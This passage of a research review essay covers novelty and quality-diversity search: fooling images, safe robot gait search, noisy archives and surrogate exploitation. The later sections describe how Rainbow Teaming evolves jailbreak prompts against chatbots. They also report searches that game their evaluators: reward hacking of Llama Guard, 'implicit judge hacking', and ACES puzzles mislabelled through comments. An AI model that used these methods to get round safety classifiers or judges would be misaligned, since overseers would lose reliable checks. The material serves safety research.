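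The same kind of loop can also produce what its designers want. In *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, Lehman, Risi and Clune evolved objects and scored each one by rendering it from six angles and multiplying the network's confidences. To score 50%, an object needs an average confidence of about 89% per view, so a pattern that works from only one side fails. Many of the objects were recognisable, and in a user study, people were better at recognising those that the network classified with higher confidence.

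The six views may explain the difference, since they tie the score more closely to shape, but the object experiment also used a different encoding and network. Some shortcuts remained. Lehman and colleagues let the background colour evolve, partly because a network trained on photographs of fish in water might recognise a fish only against blue.

### Later classifiers

AlexNet dates from 2012, and better networks might be harder to fool. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) reran the experiment on AlexNet and two later ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. They also tried a much simpler attack, which starts from a black image, changes one random colour value at a time, and keeps the change only if confidence in a chosen class rises. The table gives median confidence across the 1,000 classes.

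| Network | CPPN, original budget | Raw pixels, original budget | Raw pixels, larger budget | One image, changed step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 25.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 28.7% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

As the AlexNet row shows, evolving raw pixels can fool an ImageNet network if the search runs long enough. With about six times as many evaluations per class, the same method's result on AlexNet rose from 25.9% to 99.9%. The method seemed poor in 2015 mostly because the search was too short. In a loop with no stopping point, a filter that withstands a short test may therefore still fail later.

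Newer classifiers were not reliably harder to fool. ResNet-50 resisted the evolutionary attacks best, but the transformer was the easiest to fool with raw pixels. The step-by-step attack changed less than 4% of the image on average. It uses no population or archive, so its results support the unpublished single-class result from 2015.

Gupta and colleagues also retrained the networks with a class of fooling images. ResNet-50's median confidence in evolved raw-pixel images fell from 79.5% to 2.6%, but the step-by-step attack still reached 99.7% when allowed three times as many attempts. On the retrained AlexNet, median confidence for CPPN images was still 84%, far above the 11.7% in the 2015 study. One likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, whereas the 2015 study trained a whole new network.

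*Image encoders* have largely replaced classifiers with a fixed list of classes. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, which a program compares with the list for a caption or another picture. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) used evolution to find images that fool CLIP, a widely used encoder for pictures and text.

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, applied the step-by-step attack to CLIP and the newer DINOv3. For CLIP, they started from a white canvas and changed under 1% of its colour values on average. The resulting images matched a chosen ImageNet caption better than real photographs did, with an average similarity of 0.33 against 0.27. They then mixed 1,000 such images, one per class, into 1.28 million real photographs and searched the set with each class's caption.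 For 32.1% of the captions, the top result was the nearly blank image made for that class.

Images made by changing the same number of values at random, without feedback from the encoder, matched their targets no better than chance. They were just as sparse and just as unlike photographs as the successful images, so unfamiliarity alone did not cause the errors. Finding them took a search guided by the encoder. The successful images mostly failed on other encoders, and cropping, blurring or compressing them weakened the match. This fragility fits small, scattered pockets of error better than the single large region in the 2015 explanation, although the pockets must be common for such a crude search to find them so often.

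### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images can make confident errors even when no one searches for inputs that fool them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without attaching them. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time.

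Models differ widely in how they respond to blank images. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) tested nine models with downloadable weights on such images. The Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93–98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B committed to an answer in 72%. A model that usually declines might be a useful second check. In one medical example from Gupta and colleagues, an encoder ranked a nearly blank image above 500 real chest X-rays, and Qwen3-VL-8B correctly replied that it was not an X-ray. But the search had optimised that image against the encoder, not against Qwen, so the example is weak evidence of what would happen if the search used Qwen's answers to select images.

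Training can reduce these errors. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained ten base models to withhold an answer when the image does not support one. The rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models also refused to answer on some valid images. Errors on blank images disappeared, and the remaining errors came from wrong images of the right general kind, such as another patient's scan. The test used a fixed set of bad inputs, not a search for new ones. The digit networks of 2015 also learned to classify the fooling images in their training data, but a new search produced different images that fooled them.

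## Robots that search for new behaviours inside a safety limit

The image classifiers learned their decision rules entirely from examples, so a search could find errors anywhere in those rules. In *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022) tested a search for new behaviours with a limit that did not have to be learned, a circle on the floor around a simulated robot. The robot stepped outside the circle about once per 10,000 trials on average.

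The robot had six legs and 18 joints, and each candidate was a set of rhythmic signals for its motors. The goal was an archive of gaits that together covered every walking direction. Ordinary quality-diversity search starts every trial from the same position, so someone would have to carry a real robot back each time. In the reset-free version, each trial starts where the last one ended, so a series of badly chosen gaits could take the robot anywhere.

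### How the robot chose its next gait

The method depends on a *dynamics model*, a group of neural networks that predict the robot's next state from its current state and motor commands. Feeding each prediction back in as the next starting state simulates a whole gait. The search breeds gaits, tests them with the model, and puts those that look new or better than the ones already in the archive into a buffer of candidates for actual trials.

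Lim and colleagues score the safety of a position s by its distance from the dangerous region Ω:

ε(s) = (dist(s, Ω) − β) / (D − β)

Here D is the largest such distance encountered and β is an optional margin. In a circle with a radius of 2 metres and no margin, a robot 1.5 metres from the centre is 0.5 metres from danger and scores 0.25. The score is 1 at the centre and 0 at the edge.

Each trial then runs as follows.

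1. The model predicts where each candidate gait would take the robot from its current position.
2. A safety rule removes the risky candidates. In the main experiment, the predicted movement had to point within 90 degrees of the direction to the centre, and usually somewhat closer.
3. The robot performs the most novel of the remaining gaits.
4. The system adds the result to the archive and retrains the networks on the recorded movements.

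If the robot leaves the safe region, a recovery policy suspends the search for new gaits. From the gaits the robot has already performed, it selects the one predicted to improve safety the most.

The table gives means and standard deviations over 10 runs. A reset means the experimenters put the robot back at the start because it had strayed more than 50 centimetres outside.

| Method | Resets | Steps outside the region | Recovery steps |
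|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quality-diversity search | 54.0 ± 4.2 | 908.0 ± 74.1 | none available |
| Dynamics model without the safety rule | 114.0 ± 17.8 | 1,039.5 ± 51.0 | none available |
| Reset-Free Quality-Diversity | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.0 ± 2.8 | 3.5 ± 9.9 |

Ordinary search spent about 9% of its steps outside the safety limit. Adding a dynamics model didn't help by itself, so the safety came from choosing gaits by their predicted end points. The safe version's mean of 1.0 and standard deviation of 2.8 imply that nearly all its steps outside the limit came from a single run. The safe version also built slightly better archives than the version without the safety rule.

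### Why the circle held

The circle was fixed and the rule matched the property it was meant to protect, so even a strange gait could not exploit an error in the rule. Only the prediction of movement was learned, and every trial tested it. A false acceptance occurred when a gait that the model predicted would end inside the circle ended outside it. The robot's measured position revealed the error at once, which triggered the recovery policy and gave the model new training data. A judge that wrongly passes a dangerous program is not corrected in this way.

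Lim and colleagues also tried a minimal rule that accepted any gait with a predicted end point inside the region. This rule was relatively unsafe, even though the region's boundary was exact. The stricter rule left more room for prediction errors.

Diversity also helped safety, because a robot that can walk in every direction usually has some way back. When the imagined search had a specific target, such as gaits on which the networks disagreed most, archive coverage and the safety record both got worse. Lim and colleagues suspect that the targeted searches left too narrow a choice of gaits.

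Novelty pressure still had some effect on the filter. The networks' predictions tend to differ for gaits unlike those in their training data, and their safety predictions are least reliable for those gaits. In a harder test, in a 4 × 4 metre room with up to 15 columns, the experimenters stopped favouring novelty and instead favoured gaits that would end far from obstacles and for which the networks made similar predictions. They thought pursuing novelty might have raised the archive's score slightly but would have made the robot less safe.

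All of this took place in simulation, with the layout of the danger known in advance. A real robot could map its surroundings with a camera, as Lim and colleagues suggest, but then the boundary would be an estimate too. The rule checks only where a gait ends, so a gait could in principle hit an obstacle on the way. It also covers only one kind of danger, so a robot that fell over in the middle of the circle would count as safe.

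### Pendulums with a forbidden zone

*Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) combined a given limit with a learned model in two standard control problems. In the first, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright without letting it pass through angles between 20 and 30 degrees. In the second, called Acrobot, a double pendulum earns more reward the higher its tip goes, but any height above 3 is unsafe, so seeking more reward pushes the tip towards the limit.

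At every time step, a planner simulates 100 small control networks for ten steps on the learned model and applies the first action of the best one. In the safe version of MAP-Elites, each cell keeps the controller with the least predicted danger, and reward only breaks ties. The planner breeds from controllers with no predicted danger and fills any shortfall with random ones.

The paper reports violations as a share of time steps. Since an episode lasts 200 steps, the shares convert to the counts in brackets.

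| Planner | Pendulum, unsafe steps | Acrobot, unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAP-Elites | 3.01% (about 6 per episode) | 25.6% (about 51) |
| Safe MAP-Elites | 0.63% (about 1) | 1.1% (about 2) |
| Random action sequences with the same safety rule | 0.35% (under 1) | 1.1% (about 2) |

The limit was less effective than the circle. On Acrobot, safe MAP-Elites had a violation rate of 2.45% in the first 15% of training, when the model had been trained on little data. The safety limit also reduced the average reward on Acrobot from 2.12 to 1.64. Paolo and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong model could easily lead the agent into unsafe states.

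Random action sequences were about as safe as MAP-Elites, so the safety came from the rule and the model rather than the search for diversity. The test was also a weak one for the model, because with only 100 controllers per decision, a planner has few chances to find one whose danger the model misses. A much longer search would presumably find more.

### Lucky elites

In both experiments the simulator gave exact positions. Noisy measurements produce lucky elites, candidates that win a cell because of measurement error, and the size of the resulting bias depends on how many candidates compete for the cell.

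Suppose 16 robots compete for one cell. Each has a true walking speed of 1.0 metres per second, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). The elite's recorded speed will therefore average about 1.18, although a second test would average 1.0. With four robots, the highest draw is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the recorded speed averages about 1.10.

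The inflated record then blocks better candidates. A robot with a true speed of 1.1 has only about a 22% chance of beating a record of 1.18 in one trial. The bias is smaller when the candidates' true speeds differ. If those speeds also have a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner's record is about 0.25 above the average, and half of that lead comes from its higher true speed.

Real archives can be much less accurate than this. In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, Flageat and Cully (2020) added small random errors to the score and the descriptor in three tasks, including one with a walking hexapod. They re-evaluated each cell 50 times. When the search had evaluated each candidate only once, fewer than 20% of the elites were in the right cell. The grids had about 10,000 cells, so a small error could easily move a robot into a neighbouring one.

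Scores also fall when robots are re-evaluated. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) repeated every evaluation 50 times for archives of four kinds of simulated walker. A variant of MAP-Elites that uses a learned estimate of which changes improve a gait lost less than 20% of its best robot's score for every kind of walker, and less than 5% for two of them. Ordinary MAP-Elites lost significantly more for all four.

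In their later study of uncertain domains, Flageat and Cully included a baseline that fills the same grid with random candidates without optimising them. On one walking task, this random archive had a higher total score than MAP-Elites after re-evaluation, so the losses had cancelled out the benefit of the search. They attribute this to MAP-Elites repeatedly testing near-copies of its elites until one gets a lucky score.

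Earlier work found that MAP-Elites favours candidates whose behaviour varies widely between trials, because these can land in several cells and so survive more easily. This bias comes from the division into cells, not from the scores. In this case novelty pressure itself selects for unpredictable robots, which is a problem if safety depends on predicting what they will do.

The same selection bias appears when language models rewrite their own instructions. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, a model proposed four rewrites at a time, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These loops keep only one candidate, so selection can favour a lucky candidate even without an archive or novelty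 pressure.

Not every drop on re-evaluation is due to lucky selection. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search for reward formulas for training agents. The three best formulas from an evolutionary optimiser all scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower on fresh random seeds. Lucky selection would explain that drop, but not why the three best formulas from a random search all scored higher. The new seeds may have suited some formulas better than others.

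### What repeated measurement costs

Evaluating each candidate several times and averaging the results reduces random error, but N evaluations divide it only by √N. In *Extract-QD Framework*, Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) compared methods using a fixed total of 1,024 evaluations per generation. With that total, evaluating each candidate 32 times reduces the error to about 18% of its original size but also reduces the number of new candidates from 1,024 to 32.

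Repetition can also hurt exploration because early gaits are often unreliable, and averaging removes them before they can lead to better ones. Flageat and Cully found that with a budget of 256 evaluations per generation, repeated sampling did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites. They concluded that admitting diverse candidates first and reassessing them later is more promising.

*Extract-QD Framework* follows this advice. Its method spends a quarter of each generation's evaluations on retesting elites, which are removed from the archive and must compete for a place using all their results so far. Each cell also keeps up to seven runners-up in case its elite turns out to belong elsewhere. The method did at least as well as the best existing one on every task and beat all of them on the hardest, a four-legged walker.

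Retesting candidates after they enter the archive takes fewer evaluations than testing each one repeatedly before admission, but it is a weaker safety filter. A dangerous candidate that passes its first test by luck stays in the archive until its retest, and it may have offspring by then.

### Archives that exploit a learned model

Many quality-diversity searches save time by replacing the true evaluation with a *surrogate model*, a fast learned approximation. Repeated queries to the model do not average out its systematic errors. *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2018) introduced an early version of this method, which uses the model to choose promising designs, runs the true evaluation on them and improves the model with the results.

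Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding*, describe how such a search can exploit its surrogate's errors. The candidates were decks for the card game Hearthstone, and evaluating one properly took 200 simulated games. A neural network learned to predict a deck's results, and MAP-Elites filled an archive using only those predictions. Early on, the archive tends to contain what the paper calls adversarial decks, which the network rates highly but which perform badly when played.

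To correct this, Zhang and colleagues played the 200 games with every deck in that archive, retrained the network on the results and started again with an empty surrogate archive. A separate archive stored decks by their results in actual games. For comparison, they trained another network on 10,000 random decks and never updated it. The total score is the sum of the quality of all the decks in the final archive.

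| Method | Cells filled | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 14.4% | 136.9 |
| Surrogate trained once on random decks | 21.6% | 194.9 |
| Surrogate retrained during the search | 31.9% | 338.5 |

The gap between the last two rows is consistent with the adversarial-deck explanation, but a network trained only on random decks would do worse on good ones even if nothing exploited it. A surrogate frozen after a complete run of the retraining method did better still. This suggests the problem was that the network's training data lacked the decks a search would find, not that the network wasn't being retrained during the search.

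Even the retrained surrogate was imprecise. When Zhang and colleagues used its predictions to fill an archive and then played the games, 44% of the decks kept a place in the archive and only 3% landed in the predicted cell, though the average miss was 2.45 cells. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022) reported exact matches for 0.06% of generated mazes and 2.0% of Mario levels. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023), the figure was 2–4%. These results show that the surrogates were inaccurate, but not necessarily that the search exploited them, since a miss can go in any direction.

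Nguyen and colleagues had also retrained their digit networks on images the search produced, but new images kept fooling them. The card-game researchers could rely less on their network because a deck entered the final archive only after 200 actual games. An adversarial deck wasted computing time, but a false prediction could not get it into the archive. This protection requires a real test that is feasible and harmless to run, even on the worst candidates.

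## Rainbow Teaming: diverse attack prompts and the classifiers that score them

Playing 200 games is a fair test of a Hearthstone deck, but no comparable test shows whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. A person would have to judge each answer, so when a search produces tens of thousands of them, builders usually use another language model instead.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used quality-diversity search to find prompts that make a chatbot give unsafe answers. This is a form of *red teaming*, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The intended target was the chatbot's tendency to refuse harmful requests. But when the researchers used a safety classifier to select which prompts survived, the search seems to have unintentionally exploited that classifier's errors as well.

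### The search loop

The archive is a 10 by 10 grid, and each cell holds one prompt. One axis is the kind of harm a prompt asks for, and the other is how it asks. After a first batch of prompts, each round runs as follows.

1. The program picks a stored prompt at random. Separately, it picks the cell it wants to improve, favouring cells with low scores.
2. A language model called the mutator rewrites the prompt twice, once for each axis of the chosen cell.
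3. A filter discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's.
4. The target, which is the chatbot under test, answers the new prompt.
5. A third model, the judge, compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that drew the more harmful answer stays.

The judge compares each pair of answers several times, and the majority verdict decides. The comparisons use both orders, since language models tend to favour an answer because of its position.

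Ordinary MAP-Elites measures a candidate's features to find its cell. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first, then generates a candidate for it and doesn't check that the candidate belongs there. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred this because a classifier could assign prompts to the wrong cells. The drawback is that a prompt may not match its cell's label, since the label only describes what the mutator was instructed to write.

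Two other models then scored the archives. GPT-4 labelled each answer as safe or unsafe in general. Llama Guard, a classifier built to detect unsafe text, counted an attack as successful only if the answer was unsafe in the way its cell specified. GPT-4 was a held-out evaluator because it had no influence on the search. Llama Guard was only partly held out, because its scores guided the choice of cell in step 1.

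### Results in 2024 and later

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 rated about 92% of the prompts in the archive as successful against two of Meta's chat models, Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% as successful against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These percentages cover only the 100 prompts that remained in the archive, out of at least 32,000 rewrites tried (at least 16 per iteration).

Two comparisons tested whether the archive helped. In one, the mutator wrote every prompt from scratch. In the other, it could rewrite a prompt only for the cell that prompt already occupied. Both versions found fewer successful prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B than the full method did. Samvelyan (2024) confirms in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that they were otherwise identical to the full method. Evidently, a prompt that worked for one kind of harm was a useful starting point for another.

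The same method also searched for trivia questions that a small model answers wrongly. When it reused earlier questions, it filled 97% of the cells and reached a mean score of 0.91. Even without reuse, it filled 90% and reached 0.79.

These results come from models that are now old. Samvelyan reports that Meta used the method to test and improve the safety of Llama 3. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran a MAP-Elites search for attack prompts against four generations of Google's Gemma models. The share of the archive made up of successful attacks ranged from 12.3% for Gemma 4, the newest, to 33.7% for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 did worse than its predecessor in every run, so newer models were not always safer. However, three runs per model are too few for statistical significance.

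The drop from 92% to 12.3% is not a reliable measure of progress. Mitra used a different grid, different mutations and different target models, and even Gemma 2, released in 2024, scored only 19%.

### When Llama Guard chose the survivors

In an ablation, Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the comparison judge with Llama Guard. A new prompt took over a cell if Llama Guard gave its answer a higher probability of being unsafe than the answer to the cell's current prompt. This version had a higher success rate than the standard one when measured by Llama Guard, but a lower one when measured by GPT-4. The researchers also found that its prompts were of lower quality.

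They read this as reward hacking, because the prompts scored well on the measure without drawing the harmful answers it was supposed to detect. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their makers, and likewise describes a search that exploited its own evaluator.

The best evidence for this reading is that the two scores moved in opposite directions. If the new version had simply found more harmful answers, both scores should have risen. Gao and colleagues saw their proxy and gold scores diverge in a similar way.

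However, the ablation changed two things at once, replacing one model with another and a comparison with a score, so it can't show which change mattered more. GPT-4 and the comparison judge also both checked for harm in general, whereas Llama Guard checked for a particular kind, which may explain some of the gap in GPT-4's ratings. The evidence also includes no human ratings of the answers, only GPT-4's verdicts and the researchers' impressions of the prompts.

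### Why comparisons did better

The search soon pushed Llama Guard's probability scores to their maximum of 1. After that, the archive rarely changed, because a new prompt could not score higher than the one it would replace. With the comparison judge, the search kept replacing prompts even after successful ones had filled the archive.

The ceiling also makes errors permanent. If a harmless answer is mistakenly scored 1.00 and its prompt takes a cell, a prompt with a truly harmful answer that scores 0.98 can never replace it. Under comparison, the occupant has to beat each new challenger.

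How much this helps depends on how many challengers draw harmful answers. Suppose the judge picks the more harmful answer 80% of the time, with independent errors. If half of the challengers draw harmful answers, the cell will hold a real success 80% of the time in the long run. If only a tenth do, it will hold one 31% of the time, because harmless challengers are so common that the judge's occasional mistakes in their favor add up. A judge that consistently made the same mistakes would do worse still.

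Scores can also be too coarse to separate good candidates from slightly better ones. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate the quality of chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs of answers, scoring the answers separately produced ties 59.8% of the time, while comparing them directly produced ties 3.9% of the time. Choosing by score captured 21.1% of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one, compared with 61.2% for choosing by direct comparison.

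*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports the same pattern for two judges that rated descriptions of a lander's flights. The stronger judge ranked the flights more accurately than the weaker one but scored them less accurately, because it gave so many of them the same extreme scores.

Both studies tested single choices, but a search that runs for thousands of rounds has more chances to find whatever a judge wrongly prefers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features such as length or a confident tone change a model's comparisons more often than they change its separate scores. A comparison judge avoids the ceiling, but it may therefore give a long search more surface features to exploit.

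Comparison also takes many model calls. In each round of Rainbow Teaming, four of the seven calls went to the judge. *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises the original method for using so many calls and for making too little use of scores, and describes a successor that ranks prompts by score again.

### Automatic and human ratings

Samvelyan and colleagues also searched for prompts that make a model produce insecure code or help with cyberattacks. Here they replaced the comparison judge with a yes-or-no judge that followed the procedure of CyberSecEval, a security benchmark. They also used CyberSecEval to measure the final success rate, which human experts then checked.

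CyberSecEval rated every archived prompt a success against all four target models. The experts put the success rate at 94% for Llama 2-chat 7B, 92% for CodeLlama 7B Instruct, and 80% for both Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B Instruct.

A perfect score is expected when selection and evaluation use the same criterion, because the search continues until every cell satisfies it. The experts judged that between 6% and 20% of the prompts in these archives had passed by mistake. They rated only one run per model, so the differences between models may be partly due to chance.

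The ratings were closer in the general safety test, which used different models for selection and evaluation. Four of the researchers labelled the answers to 100 archived prompts and found 70% unsafe on average, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels 81% of the time, and the human raters agreed with each other 83% of the time. Random labels in the same proportions would agree about 56% of the time. This fits the idea that a measure stays more accurate when the search does not select on it, though the two tests also differed in subject matter and type of judge.

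The choice of evaluator sometimes mattered far more. When Rainbow Teaming targeted 100 specific harmful behaviours from a public benchmark, Llama Guard counted 66 successes among 1,000 prompts, while the benchmark's own classifier counted 8.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a later study with many more human labels, is more pessimistic about automatic judges. People labelled 6,642 answers from attacks on four models. On a balanced subset of these, four safety judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The test was harder than usual because it included only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out obvious refusals. But an archive also consists of answers that a judge has already selected, so a search depends on how accurate judges are on such answers.

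One of the attacks in that study samples up to 10,000 answers to a request and picks the one a judge rates as most harmful. In one comparison it had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after a correction for the judge's errors. The paper calls this *implicit judge hacking*, because the attack draws so many samples that some will fool the judge, even though it isn't designed to do that.

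Mitra's search had a similar problem. It used one small model both to guide the evolution and to count the successes. When a larger model checked 46 of the answers that the small model had labelled harmful, it confirmed 34 (74%). The first version of Mitra's paper had counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success, which made the success rates two to three times as high. Many of the extra answers were relevant to the request but harmless.

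### Variety and success

The similarity filter in step 3 is the part of Rainbow Teaming that most directly forces new prompts to differ. It discarded about 24% of the mutator's output. The researchers ran the search with and without the filter and measured how much the wording of the stored prompts overlapped, with lower scores meaning more varied prompts.

| | Success by GPT-4 | Overlap in wording |
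|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Without the filter | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Without the filter, the search could fill many cells with slightly changed copies of one effective prompt, because the categories overlap. A full grid is therefore weak evidence that the prompts are varied.

Here novelty pressure lowered the success rate by seven percentage points. Selecting for harmful answers was enough to overcome the target's refusals, just as selecting for confidence was enough to fool the image classifiers. The filter made the prompts more varied. A developer could probably block 99 near-copies by patching one weakness, while 92 differently worded prompts may need many separate fixes.

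An archive also doesn't guarantee varied prompts when others rebuild the method. *OpenRT* (2026), which compares many red-teaming methods, found that its own version of Rainbow Teaming produced almost identical prompts for different requests. In the same comparison, one of the least varied methods succeeded in 97.5% of its attacks on GPT-5.2, while a more varied one succeeded in 11%.

### Retraining and a fresh search

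The researchers then used the prompts to make the target model safer. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the archives and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

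When they ran a fresh search against the retrained model, 39% of the new archive succeeded.

The two results measure different things. The 300 test prompts came from separate runs, but the same mutator had written them for the same grid and the same original model, so they closely resembled the training data. The fresh search could adapt to the retrained model and target weaknesses that the training had missed. A developer who relied only on the 300 prompts would have thought the problem was almost solved.

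Nguyen and colleagues' retrained digit networks had the same weakness. Rainbow Teaming's result is better, since 39% is well below 92%. Samvelyan and colleagues expected more rounds of searching and retraining to lower the 39% further, but they reported only one round, and the early gains on the digit networks had not lasted.

Rainbow Teaming also tested a system prompt that told the model to be safe. Without any retraining, this cut the search's success rate from 92% to 51% as measured with GPT-4, or to 74% as measured with Llama Guard. But the model then refused some harmless questions that looked unsafe.

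### How far the analogy goes

Rainbow Teaming deliberately attacked the target's refusals. The judge rewarded each step towards a more harmful answer, and the mutator had instructions for every kind of harm on the grid. A novelty loop with a safety gate has no such instructions and doesn't reward candidates for being more dangerous, so the 92% figure is almost no help in estimating how many unsafe candidates such a loop would store.

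Mitra's data show roughly how much deliberate selection adds. Without evolution, 400 harmful requests sent to the Gemma models succeeded in 4.6% to 11.3% of cases, depending on the model. After evolution, the success rate was about three to four times as high. Even the unevolved requests were designed to be harmful, which most candidates in an ordinary loop would not be.

The ablation with Llama Guard is closer to the argument about safety filters, because nobody had set out to fool Llama Guard. It shows how a search for one thing can also select for errors in the classifier that measures it. The archive rewarded answers for looking unsafe, so it collected harmless answers that Llama Guard mistook for harmful ones, which would be false rejections in a safety filter. A loop that rewards candidates for looking safe should collect the opposite error, false acceptances, if the classifier makes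 enough of them for the search to find.

Llama Guard also supplied a graded score, so the ablation is better evidence about filters built into the score than about gates.

Dharna and colleagues also describe a case from ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles and has no adversarial aim. ACES kept its puzzles in a MAP-Elites archive with a cell for each combination of ten skills. One language model wrote puzzles for a requested set of skills, and a second labelled each puzzle with the skills it needed. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the first model began to write simple, unrelated code under comments that listed the requested skills. The second model copied the skills from the comments, so mislabelled puzzles filled most of the cells.

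In ACES, the fooled classifier supplied the descriptor, so the pressure to fill new cells rewarded its errors. The model that wrote the puzzles may only have been repeating its instructions in the comments, but the archive kept the mislabelled puzzles either way. The researchers solved the problem by hiding the comments from the labelling model. ACES supports the claim that novelty pressure can exploit a classifier without anyone intending it, although the classifier was not a safety filter and the mislabelled puzzles were harmless.

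The retraining result carries over most directly to ordinary novelty loops, because it doesn't depend on the purpose of the search. Any classifier can do well on stored examples and still fail against a search that adapts to its current outputs. To test how quickly such a loop would find those failures, one could keep Rainbow Teaming's archive and mutator, have the judge reward helpful answers, and add a safety classifier as a gate. Human raters would then count the unsafe answers that passed the classifier with the similarity filter on and off. Neither Samvelyan and colleagues nor Mitra ran this kind of test.

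## AgentBreeder: a safety score inside the search for agent designs

Rainbow Teaming used Llama Guard's score to reward prompts that drew unsafe-looking answers. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) instead rewards AI agents for looking safe. It searches for agents that do well on exam questions and that a language-model judge rates as safe, which is close to the kind of loop described in the argument about safety filters. The search found a design with a very high safety score but little practical use, though the judge may have scored it correctly.

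### How the search works

Each candidate is a multi-agent scaffold, a Python program that makes several copies of a language model work together, for example by debating an answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the programs, and the smaller GPT-4o mini acts as the agents inside them. The search starts from the seven human-written designs that Hu, Lu and Clune used. Each generation runs as follows.

1. The program tests every new scaffold on one capability benchmark and one safety benchmark.
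2. An embedding model converts each scaffold's name and code into 12 numbers, with similar programs getting similar numbers. The program uses these to group the whole population into clusters.
3. In each cluster, the designs on the *Pareto front* become possible parents. These are the designs that no other design in the cluster beats on one score while at least matching them on the other.
4. Claude rewrites one randomly chosen parent or combines two, until there are ten new designs.

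Novelty pressure comes partly from the prompt, which includes a request for new designs, as in Hu and colleagues' search, and partly from the clusters. A design unlike all the others forms its own cluster, so it can become a parent whatever its scores, much as any robot can fill an empty cell in MAP-Elites however it performs.

For the safety score, each scaffold answered 100 harmful prompts that had been reworded to get past a model's refusals. Rosser and Foerster turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into yes-or-no questions, which a language model used to judge each answer.

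The search never adds the two scores together, so high capability cannot offset a low safety score, as it could if a safety penalty were subtracted from performance. But Pareto selection keeps any design that scores highest on one measure, however low it scores on the other. Suppose a cluster holds three designs with capability and safety scores of 80 and 30, 70 and 60, and 65 and 50. The third drops out because the second beats it on both. A fourth design with scores of 35 and 95 would stay because it is the safest, even if its capability were zero.

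### The defensive runs

Rosser and Foerster ran the search for 20 generations on each of three capability benchmarks: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (57 school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They then tested the best designs on 250 new questions per benchmark. They also measured helpfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, which the search never used.

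The table gives percentages with 95% confidence intervals. "Reported" marks the design they chose as the best of each run.

| Design | Capability | Best starting design's capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reported | 62.0 ± 4.8 | 78.0 ± 3.9 | 86.0 ± 4.0 | 83.6 ± 4.4 |
| MMLU, reported | 84.0 ± 4.4 | 81.6 ± 4.8 | 84.4 ± 4.0 | 76.0 ± 5.2 |
| GPQA, reported | 36.8 ± 5.2 | 32.4 ± 6.0 | 49.2 ± 6.8 | 86.8 ± 4.0 |
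| GPQA, highest safety | 31.2 ± 6.0 | 32.4 ± 6.0 | 95.2 ± 2.4 | 49.6 ± 6.4 |
| GPQA, highest capability | 39.2 ± 5.6 | 32.4 ± 6.0 | 52.0 ± 6.8 | 57.6 ± 6.4 |

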